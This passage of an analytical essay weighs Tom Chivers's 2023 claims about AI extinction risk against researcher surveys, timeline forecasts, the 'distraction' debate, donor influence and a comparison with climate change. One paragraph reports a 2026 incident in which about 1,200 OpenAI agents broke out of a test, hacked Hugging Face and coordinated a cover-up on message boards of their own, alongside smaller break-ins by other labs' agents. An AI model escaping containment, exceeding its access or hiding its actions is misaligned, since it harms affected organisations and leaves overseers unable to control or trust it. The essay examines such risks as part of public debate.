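| Future AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same outcome from AI advances within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% | 14.4% |

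His range looks like the median and mean answers to a single question. The median is the middle answer, while a few very high answers can pull up the mean. His remark that researchers in general saw a risk "in maybe double-figure percentages" was therefore too strong for the typical respondent, though 48% of respondents in 2022 and 38% in 2023 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. He also warned that some researchers might be counting disasters other than existential ones. That was a fair warning about the first question, but the other questions were about something close to his own definition of existential risk, and their median answers were similar.

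The answers are not very consistent. The median for extinction through loss of control is twice the median for extinction from AI advances of any kind, although the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily gave contradictory answers, but the wording clearly matters. Grace and colleagues mention a related study in which college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times apart depending on the wording. Those who saw the odds of other unlikely events gave much lower estimates.

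Only 15% of the researchers contacted for the 2023 survey took part, and they may have had different views from those who didn't. An earlier survey by a different team found less concern. In 2019 its median respondent gave a 2% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction (Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Forecasting AI Progress*). The 5% is a reasonable summary of what researchers told Grace's team, but it doesn't measure the danger itself.

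### AGI by 2065

Chivers told Leslie that in a survey from a few years earlier, the average AI researcher had put a 50% chance on AGI by 2065. This was probably Grace's 2016 survey, though Grace and colleagues give the 50% date as 2061, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) rounds it to 50 years after 2016, or 2066. The 2022 and 2023 rounds asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a harder standard than AGI in the usual sense, so the dates may be too late for what Chivers meant.

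He added that since ChatGPT people had been talking about 20 or 30 years. The surveys didn't show this yet. The 2022 round, from before ChatGPT's release, had moved the date by only one year, to 2060. The next round, in autumn 2023, came about half a year after Chivers described the change and moved the date to 2047, 24 years away.

He was also right to warn that even experts forecast badly. His example was the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear power as "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction that would make it possible. (Fission wasn't discovered until five years later.) Forecasts in the surveys are also unreliable, because they change with the wording of the question and over time. In 2023, researchers asked to name a year for a given probability put a 50% chance of automating every task 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities in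 particular years put it 34 years away. When the question was about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Zhang and colleagues followed 49 researchers from 2016 to 2019 and found that their forecast moved from 2062 to 2076.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a related pattern, in which people tend to put AGI about 15 to 25 years away whenever anyone asks them. The evidence for this is limited, but Chivers's "20 or 30 years" is uncomfortably close to it. The review still relied on the 2023 survey for researchers' views. Grace had said in July 2025 that results from 2024 "should be out soon", in reply to a question from AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*

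Newer forecasts cover narrower questions. In a spring 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028.

### What Chivers has written since

No known statement by Chivers from 2024 to 2026 gives his own probability of extinction or revises the argument he made to Leslie. He was still covering the subject for Flagship in September 2026. In *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, Chivers (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic with a warning about the rush to superintelligence. Coxon thought the company was racing to get there first because it believed it was the only responsible lab.

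The next day, in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), Chivers reported that Hinton had called a 10% risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate". He also quoted Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, who now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Chivers called Christiano a longstanding believer that AI would be made safe, which makes his change of mind sound larger than it probably was, since *The AI Risk Spectrum* had already listed him at 46% the year before. Chivers gave no estimate of his own. Resignations and warnings from people this prominent were major news, so his reporting them is not much evidence of what he now believes.

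## Did extinction risk deserve more attention than AI's present harms or climate change?

Chivers told Leslie that most people had heard some version of the extinction argument but set it aside. Some thought it sounded like *The Terminator*. Others suspected that technology companies used it to avoid talking about racist and sexist software, or about how rich they were getting. The argument was also hard to explain in an 800-word newspaper column, so much of the coverage was of the "lol tech bros" type.

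He called questions about algorithmic bias "certainly not trivial" but wanted critics to say what they were comparing the algorithms with. He thought people could generally make an algorithm less racist than a human, or at least adjust it more easily. A well-known American case partly supports him. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used past spending as a stand-in for medical need. Because American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, the program underestimated how ill the Black patients were. The researchers could find the fault and greatly reduce it by changing the target, which nobody can do with a biased doctor. But one program can affect far more patients than one doctor, and somebody has to look for the flaw. The program also maximised the wrong number, which is a small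 example of what Chivers feared on a large scale.

He concluded that these real problems don't make talk of catastrophe "inherently insane or a distraction". This is logically sound, since both problems can be real. But the distraction objection is mostly a claim about which problems get attention, money and laws, and Chivers offered no evidence about that.

### The donors behind the debate

The day before the interview came out, Chivers's Semafor colleagues Albergotti and Louise Matsakis sorted the worries about AI into five groups: killer robots, job losses, bias, privacy and national security. Albergotti granted that if self-aware computers were about to take over, every other concern would be secondary. He saw no specific evidence that they were, only a guess that fast progress would continue, but he still wanted heavy public spending on research into keeping AI under control. In practice,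 then, he may not have been far from Chivers. He thought most of the other worries came from old social problems, and for job losses he suggested universal healthcare, better unemployment benefits and affordable housing.

Matsakis focused more on funding. She argued that the most extreme warnings came from a small group, many of them in effective altruism, and that rich donors had given this group outsized influence in Silicon Valley and politics. Musk had given $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, which Jaan Tallinn, a Skype developer, had co-founded. Meanwhile, the working conditions of people who label training data, deepfake pornography and the use of stolen artwork had received relatively little attention. She also thought the culture of "AI safety" had made labs more secretive, which made their models harder for outsiders to study.

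Later research partly supported her. Shazeda Ahmed's *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (2023) described a study she and colleagues at Princeton began in spring 2022. They found that the field's money went to online forums, career advice, forecasting, technical research and competitions with prize pools of up to $1 million. A growing number of newcomers had no tie to effective altruism but still had to pass through institutions the movement had shaped. Ahmed was less fair about the worry itself, which she placed "hundreds of years from now", whereas the AI researchers in Grace's surveys were thinking in decades.

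Matsakis was explaining why one danger got so much attention, and the funding is good evidence on that point. She didn't quite claim that the funding made the arguments about that danger false. A donor's motives can't do that, and Hinton and Bengio had built their reputations in machine learning, well outside this network. Some of her explanation applies to Chivers too, since he had learned the subject largely from the rationalists, whose circles overlap with effective altruism.

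### Urgency and the size of the stakes

Lazar and two colleagues accepted that the advances of 2023 might have made a rogue AI more likely. They denied that preventing one was a global priority, because a priority should be urgent as well as important. They argued that if the signatories of the extinction statement thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should have shut down their data centres at once. If the signatories thought the danger depended on a further scientific advance that nobody could predict, then risks that were already here should come first. Lazar and his colleagues also argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do the same damage much sooner than a rogue AI, and pointed out that the executives who wanted to be trusted to protect people from AI were also selling it.

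Their dilemma leaves out a middle position. Somebody can think the danger is 20 years away and still want to start now, because the preparation may take 20 years. Yudkowsky thought it could take 30. A company head may also believe that closing one lab would only hand the lead to another, although he has a strong interest in believing this. The argument about power is harder to answer, because the executives were asking for rules while running the largest companies the rules would cover.

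Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, objected on grounds of justice. The blog post *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes her as saying that AI systems already threatened or harmed low-paid workers, Black people, women and disabled people, and that waiting for a danger that also reached the most privileged person in the world implied that the earlier harms didn't matter. This is a strong argument against waiting, but a weaker one against worrying about extinction, which would kill the same low-paid workers along with everyone else.

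The journal Nature went further in June 2023, in the editorial that Chivers later put on his podcast's reading list. It called the extinction warnings "fearmongering narratives" and said they helped technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggested commercial aviation, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI. Nature would therefore have needed to be extremely confident that the danger was unreal, and Price thought it had nothing like the expertise to justify that. He also considered the objection, known in writing on existential risk as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities matter, his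 rule could forbid almost anything as long as somebody claims a big enough disaster. He thought this had little bearing on AI, because the probabilities people were giving were far from tiny.

Price's rule sets a low bar for taking a danger seriously, so it is a good answer to anyone who wants to stop discussing extinction risk. It is a much weaker answer to Lazar and colleagues, who wanted extreme risks to be part of the conversation without dominating it, because a government can't use the rule to decide how to divide its budget. Price himself wanted the two kinds of risk handled together.

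### Does talk of extinction distract people?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich, is the best direct test. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep differences in wording as small as possible.

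Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who had read the extinction headlines should have rated these harms lower than the control group did.

| Effect of reading extinction headlines, compared with reading none | Earlier study | Third study |
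|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5 scale) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5 scale) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

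The last row has the only sign of distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, but the result narrowly missed significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. It did not reappear in the larger third study. Judging by the published figures, any real fall there was probably smaller than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, which is decent evidence against the effect. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

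Other work also suggests that ordinary people are hard to distract from nearer problems. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health.

The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* took the Zurich result too far by treating it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Five headlines are much less exposure than months of news coverage. Participants also did not have to choose between dangers, since they could give every one a ten, whereas editors have limited front-page space and foundations have limited budgets.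 The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments weigh against distraction in individual minds but leave open what happens to funding, expertise, political agendas and regulation.

Nobody has run an experiment on whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from AI's present harms, and the record from 2023 is mixed. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, pointed out that the total amount of attention need not be fixed. Alarm about extinction could make people more interested in AI's dangers generally, and some of that interest could extend to bias or privacy. He cited an early study which found that work on present harms gained attention and resources over the rest of 2023. That August, for instance, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League,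 which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million, over twice its 2021 grant. Häggström, whose own sympathies are mainly with the safety side, warned that many other things had also changed that year.

The objection looks strongest in lawmaking. At the Bletchley Park summit, three of the four sessions on risk were about extreme dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. But Ahmed noticed that it invoked the Defense Production Act, a law with real force, for the most powerful models, and offered vaguer "standards" and "guidelines" for known harms. Britain's House of Lords, by contrast, called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact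 prevent cultural imposition*. Nobody can know what any of them would have done without the talk of extinction.

### The same dispute in September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which Chivers covered for Flagship, restarted the argument with a much larger audience. His post had over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counted at least four similar warnings since 2023 from more senior people.

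The charge that extinction warnings are marketing also returned, and Anthropic's finances made it more plausible. The company was weeks away from going public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, and Axios reported that many people read Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), in Jacobin, argued that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) made much the same case in the business press.

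This explains a chief executive's warning better than it explains Coxon's. He had left the company, and he accused it of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which would be a strange way to attract investors. Lennard (2026) acknowledged in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that AI shares had fallen during the panic, but a few days of losses are weak evidence.

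Lennard had a better argument, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. She wrote that, whatever the executives believed, talk of extinction was a convenient way to avoid the harms their products were already doing, and that it came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. But that opposition had grown during three years of prominent extinction warnings, which is some evidence that the warnings hadn't suppressed it.

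Other critics attacked how the industry described its products. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who studies the technology's harms, said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that executives were presenting unreliable systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) quoted their earlier line that doomers and boosters are two sides of one coin, since both think powerful AI is inevitable and will be good if people handle it well. That describes several company heads but not Yudkowsky, who wanted governments to stop the technology.

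The biggest difference from 2023 was that AI systems had slipped out of their developers' control. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, Futrelle (2026) described how about 1,200 OpenAI agents had broken out of a test, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and coordinated an attempted cover-up on message boards they had built for themselves. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed smaller break-ins by their own agents. Futrelle noted that the agents were not superhumanly intelligent, and hacking a website is very far from causing extinction. Still, the incidents make it hard to treat loss of control as a purely future problem that competes with present harms for attention. They also count against Gebru's contrast, because a system can be both unreliable and dangerously capable.

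### Is AI a greater existential threat than climate change?

Lazar and colleagues complained that the extinction statement left out climate change. Leslie had already suggested to Chivers that AI was the bigger existential threat, but that people paid more attention to climate change. Chivers answered, "I think that's right."

His reason was that mainstream climate science, as he understood it, predicts a world much worse than it would have been without warming, but in which people still get richer and have more food. He expected the median person in 2100 to be better off than the median person in 2000. He added that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific panel, might be too optimistic, and that people had to pay attention to "tail risks", unlikely but terrible outcomes such as a runaway greenhouse effect like the one on Venus, with boiling oceans. He thought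 an AI, by contrast, could kill everyone because it could hunt down the survivors.

The first half of this is a fair summary, though Chivers is too confident about incomes. The IPCC's sixth assessment, finished twelve days before the interview appeared, projected about 3.2°C of warming by 2100 if governments did not go beyond the policies they had committed to by the end of 2020. It also found that climate change had slowed the growth of farm productivity over the previous 50 years without stopping it, which matches Chivers's picture of a brake on progress. But the IPCC doesn't forecast incomes. Its scenarios assume economic growth, generally without subtracting the damage from warming, and it found the published estimates of that damage too inconsistent to give a reliable range.

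His comparison is also lopsided, because he set the central estimate for climate change against a "quite realistic scenario" for AI in which everybody dies. Extinction isn't the central forecast for AI, since the typical researcher in the surveys he relied on gave it about a 5% chance. He did mention an extreme climate outcome, but a Venus-like Earth was a poor example, because climate scientists think human emissions are very unlikely to be able to cause that. The more serious worry is that extreme warming could combine with famine, war and disease. Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers had dangerously neglected this possibility, including whether it could end in extinction. They couldn't say how likely it was, but the lack of research is no reason to assume that the probability is low.

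Comparing the worst outcomes of AI and climate change probably still favours Chivers. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI. These are his own judgements, and he helped to found effective altruism. But the AI risk would still be larger if he had overestimated it tenfold, and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by AI is also above his climate figure. Someone who agrees with LeCun that the AI risk is below 0.01% would rank climate change higher. The climate estimates at least start from well-tested physics, while the AI estimates are mostly informed opinion.

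None of this supports the other half of Leslie's suggestion, about attention, which Chivers agreed to without arguing for it. His strict definition of existential risk would exclude a disaster that killed a billion people, and most of the harm scientists expect from climate change is harm that people would survive. How much attention a problem deserves depends on that harm too, and on how much good the extra attention would do. Far fewer people worked on AI safety than on climate change in 2023, so one more person might well have achieved more there. That would have been a better argument for shifting some attention to AI than the ranking of existential threats, and it wouldn't have required anyone to follow the interview's subtitle and worry less about the climate.
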